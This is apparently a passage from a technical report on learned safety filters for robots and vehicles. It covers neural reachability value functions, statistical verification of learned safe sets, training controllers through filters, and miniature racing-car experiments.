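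In a separate test, an autonomous racing controller drove the car with value functions trained on different sets of tracks. Average lap times on the oval varied by only 3.1%, although one of the value functions had not been trained on that course. The car stayed in the corridor even though measured accelerations differed from the model's by up to 3.2 m/s² in some directions, about a third of gravity. This is encouraging evidence that the filter tolerates model error, but the filter's guarantee doesn't explain the result because it assumes a valid model. Sahin and colleagues describe the learned value function as uncertified.

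The tests used two courses, both on dry ground. The safety margin applied only to the centre of gravity, so part of the car could cross the line without counting as a failure. The model didn't include rolling over or tyre wear. The wrong friction values tested were also fairly close to the true one. In simulation at this level of grip, failures first appeared at assumed values of 0.72 and 1.12, and the researchers didn't try either on the real car.

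## Neural-network value functions and their guarantees

The value function that kept the professional driver inside the oval corridor was a neural network. A grid with 100 points for each of the car model's eight variables would have needed 10¹⁶ points. A network replaces the grid with a formula that takes the state as input and returns an estimate of the value. Training the network can take hours, but evaluating it takes milliseconds. However, the designer gives up the safety guarantee, because the estimate can be wrong in any state by an amount that nobody knows in advance.

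### A small error in the wrong direction

Suppose a network has learned the value function of the car driving towards the wall, except that its output is 10 cm too high in every state. Its zero level lies slightly outside the maximal safe set, so it marks as safe some states from which a crash is inevitable. A projection filter lets the task controller use up the whole estimated margin. If the controller keeps driving towards the wall, the true margin falls to −10 cm and the car hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s. If the output were 10 cm too low, the car would stop 10 cm short of the wall.

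The sign of the error therefore matters as much as its size. *ConDR* (2026) explains this using the residual, the amount by which a network fails to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. A positive residual pushes the learned value above the true one, so unsafe states can be classified as safe, while a negative residual only enlarges the region marked as unsafe. Ordinary training reduces the size of the residual without favouring either sign. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, note that this problem is worse for a network that must cover many obstacle layouts, because it can be wrong about rare layouts without anyone noticing. They design their network so that the remaining error is conservative.

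Designers can rule out some errors completely. The true value never exceeds the present margin g, so *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* has the network learn only a nonnegative correction and subtracts it from g. No state inside a known obstacle can then be marked safe, however large the network's error, but an unsafe state outside the obstacle still can. At 24 m from the wall and 20 m/s, the right correction is 25 m, and a network that returns 23.5 m would mark the car as safe even though it will hit the wall.

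### Fitting a network to the equation

Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, train a network without any solved examples. They pick random states and times, calculate the slopes of the network's output there, and measure how badly the output violates the equation. The training minimises

|V(x, T) − g(x)| + w · |min{ ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d), g(x) − V(x, t) }|

Here T is the end of the horizon and w sets the balance between the two terms. The first term makes the value equal the margin at T, which excludes false solutions such as the constant function from an earlier section. The second term is the residual.

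Training starts with only the end of the horizon and gradually extends to earlier times. This follows the order of the grid recursion, in which each value depends on values at later times.

The slopes of V appear in the equation and also determine the safest action, so a network whose values are nearly correct can still give the wrong action. For the car, the slope of V with respect to speed is −v/8, and a negative slope means that braking is best. Suppose the network's output has a ripple of ±1 cm that repeats every 0.5 m/s. The ripple changes the slope by up to 0.13, which is more than v/8 at speeds below about 1 m/s. At some of those speeds, the network would give accelerating into the wall as the safest action.

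Many networks use the ReLU function, which consists of two straight pieces and represents slopes poorly. Bansal and Tomlin use sine functions instead. On a collision problem with three variables, their network misclassified 0.43% of the volume. Networks with ReLU and two other common functions had mean squared errors about ten times as large as the sine network's.

Training took 16 hours for this problem and 17 hours for the same problem written with six variables. A nine-variable problem with one pursuer and two evaders took 20 hours. Engineers usually approximate such problems by combining the unsafe sets for each pair of vehicles, but this misses the states from which the pursuer can force the two evaders to collide with each other. The nine-variable network found those states. Bansal and Tomlin attribute the modest growth in training time to the simple structure of these value functions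 and don't expect it for every system. They also state that prediction errors are inevitable and make theoretical guarantees difficult.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning needs only a simulator, not the equations of motion. The training program tries an action in the simulator and uses the next state to improve its value estimate for the current state. The recursion from the section on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a poor basis for this training because it has several solutions, including a constant one, and nothing makes the estimates converge to the correct one.

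*Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual remedy, which *λ-Reachability* (2026) describes. It adds a discount factor η between 0 and 1. In this report's notation, and without disturbances, the recursion becomes

V(x) = (1 − η) g(x) + η min{ g(x), max_u V(f(x, u)) }

Each update reduces the maximum difference between any two estimates to at most η times its previous value, where η < 1, so all estimates approach the same solution. According to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this property lets temporal-difference learning, the standard form of such updates, converge to a unique value function. The argument assumes exact updates, but a network's updates are only approximate.

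The discount can also make unsafe states look safe. Because the discounted value mixes in the present margin, it is never below the true value and is often above it. For the car at 24 m and 20 m/s, the true value is −1 m. With η = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 s, the discounted value is about +1.1 m, so even a perfectly trained network would mark the car as safe. With η = 0.999, the discounted value is about −0.8 m, which correctly marks the car as unsafe, but each update is then only guaranteed to remove 0.1% of the remaining error.

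### Training against an opponent

*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) accounts for disturbances by training two policies against each other in simulation. The safety policy is trained to maximize the smallest margin, while the disturbance policy, which chooses from the allowed set D, is trained to minimize it. A third network learns to estimate the value from the recorded games. Hsu and colleagues also rank policies on a leaderboard by playing them against one another.

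The safety policy learns to withstand only the attacks it encounters during training. If the disturbance policy never finds the worst gust, the estimated value will be too high wherever that gust matters. Training may also fail to converge, since each policy keeps changing in response to the other. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that a modified version of this training converges locally, meaning that the two policies settle near an equilibrium if they start close enough to it, but a very different attack might still succeed.

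### Predictive control as a teacher

A network that fits the equation well can still be badly wrong. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) found that DeepReach produced a physically impossible solution even for a drone that moves only up and down, a problem with just two state variables and one adjustable parameter.

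They therefore give the network approximate answers to learn from. For a random state, a predictive controller tries 100 variations of a control sequence, keeps the best and repeats this ten times. The smallest margin along the final path serves as an estimate of the value. Apart from errors due to the time step, this estimate can't exceed the true value, because the machine could actually carry out the plan. Training has three phases:

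1. The network learns to reproduce the estimates.
2. The horizon grows backwards, as in DeepReach, and the network has to fit both the equation and the estimates. The program regularly computes new estimates, using the network to score what happens after the end of each plan.
3. Fine-tuning puts 100 times the usual weight on states that the network marks as safe but the predictive controller could not save.

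The table shows how much of each state space they could verify as safe, using a statistical test described below.

| Simulated system | State variables | Equation only | Predictive control only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2 and a parameter | 0% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Small racing car | 7 | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 71.3% | 43.0% | 93.7% |

For the vertical drone, a grid solution shows that 26.2% of the space is safe, so the combined method missed little. A zero means that no part of the learned safe set passed the test. Without the gradual extension of the horizon, the combined method also scored zero on both of the larger systems.

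Feng and colleagues then used the racing car's value function in a filter with a barrier condition. The task controller was a network trained to imitate a predictive controller. In 30 simulated runs of up to 25 seconds, the unfiltered car always crashed, after 36 m on average. With the filter, it never crashed and covered 187 m on average. Its average speed was about 7.5 m/s, close to the model's top speed of 8 m/s, so the filter did not prevent crashes by making the car drive slowly.

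The value function covers only one second, but that is long enough for the car to stop from top speed, which takes about 0.84 seconds of full braking at the model's limit of 9.5 m/s². The method doesn't yet account for disturbances or model error. Every run began in the verified safe set, and there were only 30 runs, the same number as in each of the friction tests.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* replaces the random variations with a search through a tree of extreme actions. Extreme actions are enough when the action enters the dynamics linearly. The resulting estimates were enough to train networks for systems with up to 13 variables.

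### Avoiding the slope

Slopes are hard to learn, so some methods, such as the gradient-free method of Feng, Sahin and colleagues, don't use them. A program can instead compare the network's values at the next states reached by several actions, as the grid recursion does.

Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*, drop the value function as well. A filter ultimately needs only a limit on the action, so their network returns that limit directly:

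a(x) · u ≥ b(x)

For the car at 25.5 m and 20 m/s, the limit would require braking at 6 m/s² or more. The network is trained on states sampled from a known safe set. Random actions are held for a short time from each state, and the data record whether the machine leaves the set. Training penalizes wrongly allowing an unsafe action more than wrongly forbidding a safe one. If no safe set is known, reinforcement learning can find the limits from simulated failures. Learning the limits simplifies the filter's design, but a learned limit can be wrong, just as a learned value can.

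### Correcting the boundary with samples

If a network's output is at most 10 cm too high, the filter can restore safety by requiring a learned value of more than 10 cm instead of zero. The difficulty is to find the right correction, δ. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, test a candidate correction as follows:

1. Take all states with a learned value above δ.
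2. Draw N of them at random.
3. Simulate the learned safety policy from each one and count the failures, k.

The designer then finds a share ε that satisfies

Σ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k

The left side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if a share ε of the states were unsafe. If this probability is at most β, the designer can say with confidence 1 − β that the unsafe share is at most ε.

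Suppose 1,000 simulations produce no failures and the designer wants 99% confidence. The condition becomes (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≤ 0.01, so at most 0.46% of the states are unsafe. With five failures, the limit rises to about 1.3%. If that is too high, the designer can raise δ and test a smaller set.

An earlier method accepted only sets in which no sampled state failed, so a few bad states could force the designer to discard a large region. In a nine-variable collision problem, accepting some failures enlarged the verified set from 56% to 81% of the state space, while the guaranteed share of safe states fell from 99.999% to 99.974%. Lin and Bansal used millions of simulations and a β of 10⁻¹⁶, so an unlucky sample was practically impossible.

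The network can also learn from the failures. In a task where a rocket had to land while avoiding no-go zones, no part of the original safe set reached 99.99% safety. After Lin and Bansal retrained the network on simulated outcomes, 19% of the state space reached that level.

*Conformal prediction* addresses the same problem by ranking errors. The designer measures how much the network overestimates the margin in many test states and sets the correction to cover, say, 94% of these overestimates. By the ranking argument used for the test stops in the previous section, this correction has at least a 94% probability of being large enough for a new state from the same distribution. Lin and Bansal prove that the usual form of conformal prediction reduces to the scenario method, and both give the formula above for learned safe sets.

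### Which states the guarantee covers

Both methods bound the share of unsafe states among those the designer samples, usually evenly across the learned safe set. A machine running under the filter doesn't visit those states evenly, because the filter lets the task controller operate freely until the machine reaches the set's boundary, where small errors in the value function become dangerous.

At 20 m/s, the network whose output is 10 cm too high marks every distance above 24.9 m as safe, while the true limit is 25 m. Up to 100 m, only 0.13% of the distances it marks as safe are unsafe, so a test of 1,000 of them would find about one failure. But with a projection filter and a task controller that keeps driving toward the wall, the car crashes every time.

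Designers can reduce this problem by sampling states where the filter will operate. For example, the designers of the full-size car described in the section on vehicles sampled states near the boundary. Designers can also adjust the correction during operation. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) combines a learned filter with adaptive conformal inference, which becomes more cautious after errors and less cautious when there are few. Such techniques control the average error rate over a long period, but the first error could still cause a crash.

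The simulations also have to represent the real machine. Lin and Bansal use examples without disturbances and leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

### Several networks instead of one

Networks trained in the same way from different random starting parameters often make different mistakes. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, tested whether a group of such networks makes a better filter. In their simulation, which had ten state variables, a car had to overtake one vehicle while avoiding an oncoming one. They trained five value functions, each with its own safety policy, and used conformal prediction to calculate a separate correction for each.

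The combined filter allows the proposed action if at least one network's corrected value is positive. Otherwise it follows the safety policy of the network with the highest corrected value. The table shows the share of 50 runs in which the car collided or left the road. The corrections were meant to hold in 94% of states.

| Filter | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Five single networks | 8%, 22%, 2%, 4% and 6% |
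| All five, choosing again at every step | 4% |
| All five, keeping the same policy until the danger passes | 6% |

The group did about as well as its better members, and the worst one barely affected it. This helps because a designer may not know in advance which network is best. But with 50 runs, the difference between 2% and 4% is a single violation, and two violations are consistent with a true rate as high as about 12%.

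The rule for combining the networks also weakens the statistical guarantee, because the filter uses whichever network's estimate is most optimistic. If each of the five corrections fails in 6% of states, at least one could fail in up to 30% of states.

The worst network had the largest correction, so its filter intervened earliest. Tabbara and colleagues explain that its safety policy had been trained mainly on states in which the task controller was about to enter the unsafe set. With a larger correction, the policy took over much farther from danger, in states that were rare in its training, and sometimes caused a violation itself. They had calculated the correction for a particular distribution of states, and changing the correction changed that distribution. For the same reason, stricter corrections did not consistently reduce violations.

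A second test keeps the filter fixed, simulates complete runs from starting states drawn from the expected conditions of use, and counts the runs that fail. The formula from the previous test then bounds the probability that a new run fails. This guarantee is more useful because it covers the states that the filter itself leads to, including those near the boundary. It still depends on the starting states, the traffic and the task controller resembling those in the test. If the designer replaces the task controller, they have to repeat the test, which removes one of the main advantages of a safety filter.

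### Checking the learned backup during operation

The filter can instead check the network's policy before relying on it. The filter in *ISAACS* works like model predictive shielding, with the learned safety policy as the backup, but it also computes forward reachable sets around the simulated path. These sets account for every allowed disturbance, assuming that a simple tracking controller steers the car back towards the path. The filter allows the action if the sets, enlarged by the car's size, stay clear of obstacles.

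This check provides the soundness that the general safety filter theorem requires, so the guarantee no longer depends on the network. A badly trained policy produces backups that fail the check, which makes the filter intervene too often but doesn't make it unsafe. The guarantee holds for every disturbance in D and in any state the machine reaches, provided that the machine started with a valid backup and the dynamics model is valid.

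Hsu and colleagues tested this on a simulated racing car with five state variables, few enough to compute the true worst disturbance on a grid. The checked filter had no violations against that disturbance. Filters that used the learned networks directly usually worked but sometimes failed. However, the checked filter was more cautious, intervening five times as often as a least-restrictive one, according to *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024).

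Their own filter replaces the reachable sets with a single simulation in which the learned safety policy plays against the learned disturbance policy. The filter allows a proposed action if, after taking it, the simulated robot reaches a known safe condition, such as a stable stance, without failing first. One simulation is fast enough for a walking robot with 36 state variables. A safety policy that keeps the robot safe under the worst disturbance also keeps it safe under every milder one, so one simulation would be enough if the disturbance policy always found the worst disturbance. The disturbance policy is a trained network, so the guarantee again depends on how well training worked. The section on robots describes tests of this filter, as well as value functions that take camera images directly as input.

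Formal verification checks the value function at the design stage. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) trains a value function for one fixed backup policy and proves that the policy keeps the system inside the learned safe set. The proof covers every state in the set, but it applies to a ReLU network that approximates how the machine moves under the backup policy. To extend the proof to the machine itself, the designer has to bound the approximation error and verify the set with a margin large enough to cover it.

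## Training a controller together with its filter

A filter changes how a machine responds to its controller. At 20 m/s and 25.5 m from the wall, for example, the filtered car brakes when the controller commands it to coast. A controller trained on the unfiltered car has never encountered this response and may repeat the command at every step. It could instead be trained with the filter switched on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training this way does not limit the controller's performance if the filter is sufficiently permissive, although many researchers expect it to, because the controller can never try the actions that the filter blocks.

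### The separation argument

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest *return*, the expected sum of rewards, weighted so that later rewards count for less. Oh and colleagues compare two problems. In the first, the learner looks for the best policy among those that never leave the maximal safe set. In the second, the learner may propose any action u, the filter turns it into φ(x, u), and the learner sees only the resulting state and reward. They use the least-restrictive filter, which they call *perfect*. It replaces unsafe actions with safe ones and leaves safe actions unchanged.

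The best possible return is then the same whether the learner trains with the filter or is restricted to safe policies. The machine executes only safe actions, whatever the learner proposes, so the filtered return can't exceed that of the best safe policy. The filter also leaves the best safe policy's actions unchanged, so the learner can reach that return. If training ends within ε of the best filtered return, the policy and filter together achieve a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

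Hsu and colleagues had already stated the separation for optimal control, and Oh and colleagues extend it to learning. The machine never fails during training. Any algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this type also converges on the filtered one, because the filtered machine is also a system with fixed rules.

The choice between switching and projection doesn't affect the best return either, because the learner can propose whichever safe action suits the task. A controller that no longer learns can't adapt this way.

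### When the premises fail

Suppose the car starts 100 m from the wall at its top speed of 20 m/s and must stop at the wall as quickly as possible without hitting it. The best safe policy holds 20 m/s for 75 m and then brakes fully, completing the trip in 6.25 s. A filter designed for a maximum braking deceleration of only 5 m/s² makes the car start slowing down 40 m from the wall, so the trip takes at least 7 s. More training can't recover the lost 0.75 s, because the filter's safe set is too small.

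A filter that changes safe actions has a similar drawback. With γ = 0.2, a filter that uses the barrier condition starts braking about 33 m from the wall instead of 25 m.

It is worse if the filter passes unsafe actions. Training a controller to maximize reward can lead it to the states where the filter is wrong if there is reward beyond the safe boundary.

The filter must also respond to the same state and proposal in the same way every time. A predictive filter that sometimes falls back on a stored plan breaks this rule unless the learner can observe the plan. A filter that changes during training also breaks it. Finally, every training run must start in the maximal safe set. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) draw a random starting state and keep it only if their predictive filter can find a plan from there.

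Even with a perfect filter, the theorem doesn't establish how long learning takes or whether a neural network will find the best policy. Oh and colleagues therefore tested the idea on a simulated wheeled robot with two tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a square wall. They built two filters from the same learned safety policy. One looked up a learned value, and the other simulated the safety policy until the robot stopped. Over five training runs per task, the simulating filter allowed no violations. The look-up filter allowed some, but fewer than occurred with either of two methods that had no filter. The filtered controllers matched or exceeded the final returns of the unfiltered ones.

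On the circling task, the controller also learned fastest with the simulating filter, probably because the task rewards high speed near the walls and the filter prevented crashes. Neither filter was perfect, so these results agree with the theorem but don't test it exactly. The absence of violations also depends on an accurate simulation of the robot, which may not be available for a real machine.

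### The proposed action or the executed one

At a distance of 25.5 m and a speed of 20 m/s, projection replaces a command to coast with braking at 6 m/s². The learner improves its policy from records of a state, an action, the next state and the reward, so the designer has to decide whether to record the original command or the braking that replaced it.

On-policy algorithms learn only from the current policy's own choices, by making them more or less likely. According to Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, their training data must therefore record the action the controller proposed rather than the one executed after filtering. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from other controllers' actions, so they can use either. Recording the executed action treats the filter's choices as expert demonstrations for the controller to imitate. A network that estimates safety must learn from the executed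 action, because that action produced the next state.

The learning algorithm may also need changes. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that projection generally disrupts Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action, and they proposed a simple alternative. They also derived corrections that remove the bias from the updates in methods that adjust the policy directly.

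Recording the proposed action has a drawback that *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* calls *action aliasing*. A proposal to coast and a proposal to brake at 5 m/s² both lead to braking at 6 m/s² and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't indicate that the second proposal was nearly right. The paper compares training with a projection filter as part of the environment to training with it as the last layer of the policy, which involves calculating how each proposal affects the executed action.

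During training, the filter can be treated as part of the environment or as a differentiable part of the policy. Both approaches have the same optimum under mild assumptions, but aliasing, where the filter maps different proposed actions to the same safe action, does more harm in the second. For example, if the filter replaces a range of proposed actions with braking at 6 m/s², a small change in the proposal doesn't change the braking. The gradient through the filter is then zero, so it doesn't show the controller how to improve its proposal. With suitable corrections, the second approach can match or beat the first.

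The usual correction is a penalty on interventions:

reward for training = task reward − α‖u_task − u‖²

The penalty is now 36α for coasting and only α for braking at 5 m/s², so it indicates which proposal is closer to the filter's action. A constant penalty would be the same for both. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results with the squared penalty.

With a perfect filter, the penalty doesn't lower the best possible return, because the policy can propose the safe action itself and avoid the penalty. But most policies choose their actions partly at random during training, and near the boundary the filter corrects some of these actions. A large α can therefore drive the learner away from states that are both safe and useful.

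### Adding the filter after training

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew a Crazyflie drone with a controller trained without a filter. When they switched the filter on, the drone followed its reference path poorly. It flew more smoothly and accurately with a controller trained with the filter and the penalty.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared training a controller through a filter with adding the filter afterward. They used a game between two simulated four-legged robots. Each robot tries to reach a line behind its opponent, and it loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first trained the filter against a simulated adversary, then trained a controller through it. For comparison, they trained four controllers with other safety methods and tested each with and without the same filter. In a second version of the game,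 one robot attacks and the other defends. Arrows show the effect of adding the filter after training.

| Training method | Wins, equal roles | Safe games, equal roles | Wins, attack and defence | Safe games, attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Ending the run at a violation | 56.0 → 51.3% | 84.2 → 87.6% | 68.1 → 46.0% | 69.7 → 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8 → 53.5% | 75.9 → 89.2% | 51.4 → 41.6% | 68.9 → 76.6% |
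| Violation budget | 37.6 → 40.5% | 65.3 → 84.3% | 22.3 → 30.6% | 46.9 → 71.4% |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2 → 44.6% | 69.1 → 91.5% | 63.0 → 49.5% | 67.6 → 75.7% |

When players had equal roles, adding the filter made every controller safer and changed its win rate by at most 7.4 percentage points. In the attack-and-defence game, the filter lowered the win rates of three of the four controllers by 10 to 22 points. Wu and colleagues explain that the filter often interrupted these controllers because they kept proposing unsafe actions. The controller trained with the filter had learned to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. It needed no extra reward to learn this, because the filter overrode its actions during training.

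Wu and colleagues also extend the separation argument to games. If both players have perfect filters, neither has a better safe strategy at an equilibrium of the filtered game. The learned filter was far from perfect, though, since even the best controller broke a rule in about a tenth of its games.

On a real robot facing a human, that controller scored in seven of ten attacks and stayed safe in eight. The next best scored in five and stayed safe in six. Ten attacks are too few to rule out chance. The other controllers ran without a filter in this test, so it can't separate the benefit of training with a filter from the benefit of running with one.

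### Learning the filter and the controller side by side

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train the filter and the controller in the same simulation. One network estimates Q(x, u), the smallest margin that will follow an action. Another network is the filter itself. It takes the proposed action and returns a corrected one directly, without searching. Training adjusts it to minimise

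‖u − u_task‖² + λ max{ 0, δ − Q(x, u) }

The first term keeps corrections small, and the second penalises actions whose estimated margin is below a buffer δ. If no action is safe, the second term penalises all of them, and a large λ favours the one with the least severe violation. A car 24 m from the wall at 20 m/s would then brake fully even though it can't avoid the crash, whereas projection would have no solution.

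The controller learns from the task reward alone, and its actions pass through the current filter. Zhang and colleagues use Oh and colleagues' theorem to show that a perfect filter would not reduce the return, but they state that their learned filter has no such guarantee.

The method was tested on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, which had to walk near areas reserved for people. The robot stayed out of these areas in 99.95% of 4,096 walks and kept 97% of the return of an unfiltered controller, which was safe in only 80.4% of walks. But a much simpler barrier filter, which treats the robot as a moving point, was safe in 99.71% of walks with almost the same return, or about twelve violations compared with two.

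In a harder test, the simulator pushed the robot at the start of each run. The robot stayed safe in 85.5% of runs with FAITH, 84.5% with the best barrier filter and 21.5% with the unfiltered controller. FAITH earned less return than the barrier filters because the robot often let itself fall away from the protected area, which didn't count as a failure. A real humanoid did the same under a strong push, but Zhang and colleagues give no success rates for the real robot.

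Experiments on two smaller problems tested which parts of the method matter. In one, a point accelerates along a line and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, although the reward is highest 2 units away. The other is a version of the circling task. Each result is an average over three training runs.

| Version | Point: safe runs | Point: return | Circling: safe runs | Circling: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
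| Full method | 100% | −220.6 | 100% | 19.2 |
| New controller trained through the finished filter | 99.98% | −221.1 | 100% | 18.5 |
| Controller trained without the filter | 97.5% | −230.5 | 98.4% | 9.0 |
| No training data from the backup policy | 83.9% | −221.6 | 97.7% | 18.2 |
| Largest λ cut to a quarter | 0.01% | −208.2 | 95.3% | 19.0 |

Training the controller without the filter halved the return on the circling task. In the last row, which covers the line task, the controller earned more reward by pushing past a weak filter, and almost every run left the allowed region. Training through a barrier filter that ignored the point's acceleration limit had the same effect at a loose setting, where no runs were safe, but at a more cautious setting 99.95% were safe.

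### Learning without a simulator

FAITH learns from failures in simulation. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, instead start from a definition of failure and some recorded data, and repeat three steps:

1. Train a group of networks to predict the next state. Where they disagree, the model is uncertain.
2. Inside this model, train a filter to avoid both failures and uncertain regions.
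3. Train the controller through the filter, using the model and the real system, and add the new data to the records.

As the data grow, the model becomes reliable in more states, so the filter can permit more actions. Within each round, the new filter stays fixed while the controller learns, which satisfies the requirement for fixed rules.

The filter's network outputs a limit on the action, as in the method of Lavanakul and colleagues, but represents it more compactly, as a vector of length between 0 and 1. The vector points towards the allowed actions, and the longer it is, the more actions the filter blocks. For a single action between −1 and 1, an output of 0.1 allows everything above −0.8, while 0.9 allows only actions above 0.8. Training rewards the filter for each step without a failure or an uncertain prediction, and penalises long vectors so that the filter doesn't block more than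 necessary.

Eisele and colleagues tested the method in ten training runs each on a cart that balances a pole and a simulated walker with 17 state variables. It had at least a hundred times fewer failures than three other methods, and no run on the cart had more than one failure. Among the safety methods, it had the highest return on the cart and tied for the highest on the walker. A method with no safety mechanism had a higher return on both.

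When the filter's network was trained to learn the limit in the older form, it never became reliable on the cart. Without the penalty on long vectors, the filter was still safe, but the controller got less reward.

These counts exclude any failures during the initial data collection, which can itself be dangerous. Safety also depends on the model being accurate wherever its networks agree. On the walker, the return soon stopped improving, and Eisele and colleagues consider it a limitation of the method to expand the reliable region in such large state spaces.

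### Removing the filter after training

A robot may lack the computing power to run a filter, or its sensors may be too noisy for one. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, therefore use a barrier filter only in training and add a penalty, so that the controller learns to be safe without it. For a proposed velocity v and a filtered velocity v_safe, they add to the reward

min{ 0, ∇h · v + ch } + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

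The first term is negative if the proposal breaks the barrier condition, and the rest falls towards −1 as the correction grows. Suppose a robot is 0.5 m from an obstacle and c is 2 per second, so the filter limits its approach speed to 1 m/s. With σ = 0.5 m/s, a proposal of 1.5 m/s receives a penalty of 0.5 for breaking the condition and another of 0.63 for the correction.

They tested the idea on a simulated point that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table gives success rates in 1,000 random layouts.

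| Used in training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The controller trained with the filter but no penalty came to depend on the filter, and did worse without it than a controller that had never had one. The penalty accounts for nearly all of the success without a filter. With the filter off, the controller trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded 92.7% of the time and the one trained with only the penalty 91.9%, which are too close to tell apart with 1,000 layouts. Adding the filter in training helped more when random disturbances affected the motion, raising success from 87.6% to 91.7%. Removing the filter from the best controller still raised its failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

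Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to avoid obstacles and climb stairs. With the filter removed after training, the real robot changed its own velocity when commands steered it towards an obstacle. It also climbed steps 30 cm high, where the robot caught its feet and stumbled when using a controller trained without the filter and penalty. These are demonstrations without failure counts, and the robot has no safety guarantee once the filter is removed.

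### Does the filter hide an unsafe controller?

A filtered controller with no violations may have learned nothing about safety, because the filter may have corrected every mistake. Wang (2026), in *Who Earns the Safety?*, calls this *filter masking* and proposes measuring the violation before and after filtering:

before = max{ 0, −h(f(x, u_task)) }  and  after = max{ 0, −h(f(x, u)) }

Here h is the safety margin and f is the model. Wang also records how much each safety layer changes the action and repeats the tests with a layer switched off.

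Wang applied these measures to simulated heating systems, in which a violation means an uncomfortable room temperature. Two layers corrected the controller's commands: a barrier filter, and a guard that kept commands close to those in recorded data. They reduced the average violation from 0.74 to 0.30 for a simple rule-based controller, but increased it for all six learned controllers, from 0.04 to 0.31 for the one that Wang recommends. In these six cases the layers made violations worse rather than hiding unsafe proposals, probably because the guard moved commands towards the recorded ones at the expense of comfort.

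Switching off the guard showed that one controller depended on it, which the ordinary results had not shown. The controller used an average of 586 kWh per run with the guard but 2.6 million kWh without it, because it chose combinations of commands that make no physical sense. The barrier filter stayed on in this test, so the test does not show whether the controller also depended on the filter.

Wang's measure covers only the next step, which is too short a horizon for many machines. If the car is 25.5 m from the wall at 20 m/s and coasts for one step, it is still 23.5 m away, so the measure is zero even though the car can no longer stop in time. The value function is −1.5 m for the same proposal. A count of violations before filtering should therefore include every proposal that would leave the safe set, even if it doesn't cause an immediate failure.

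The reply to the masking objection is that the filter is part of the deployed system. The theorem of Oh and colleagues covers the controller and filter as a pair, not the controller alone. Without a penalty, training does not favor a safe proposal over an unsafe one that the filter turns into the same action. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues likewise see no problem in a controller that depends on its filter, as long as the filter stays on.

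This reply is convincing for a filter that is sound and always running. It is weaker for a filter that is learned, may miss a deadline or may rely on an invalid model, because the controller's own behaviour then matters too. If the filter were off in one run out of 100, then at the success rates Yang and colleagues report, the controller trained with the filter alone would fail in 1.8% of all runs, and the one trained with the filter and the penalty would fail in 1.1%.

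## Safety filters on vehicles

A car near the limit of its grip is a hard test for a safety filter. Steering and braking compete for the same grip, and a car that goes too fast on the straight may not leave the track until the next bend. Researchers have therefore often tested filters on racing cars, first on scale models and later on full-size cars.

### A miniature racing car

In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021), Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues used a predictive filter to keep a 1:28 scale remote-controlled car at ETH Zurich on a track 80 cm wide. To their knowledge, nobody had run experiments with such a filter on a machine this fast and nonlinear.

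The dynamics model has six state variables: two for position and one each for heading, forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. It is a *bicycle model*, which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel. A tyre formula describes how the sideways force levels off as the tyre slips, which matters in fast bends.

The filter ran 80 times per second and planned 60 steps ahead, or 0.75 s. That horizon would limit the full-size car in the wall example to 6 m/s if every plan had to end at a standstill. Tearle and colleagues instead let a plan end with the miniature car driving steadily along the centre line. In a bend of constant radius, steady driving means a fixed steering angle, speed and rate of turn. They calculated these for 21 curvatures, from a tight left-hand bend through a straight to a tight right-hand bend. They then built an ellipsoidal terminal set much as in the section on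 predictive filters, except that a single feedback rule had to work at all 21 curvatures.

A thousand searches with the full model found no state from which the car would leave this set. However, the set is invariant only while the curvature stays constant. Where a straight meets a bend, the steady state jumps, and the proof doesn't cover the jump. Tearle and colleagues considered the set conservative enough to allow for this in practice. They also softened the track limits and the terminal condition so that the solver would always have a solution. The filter therefore had no safety proof for the whole track.

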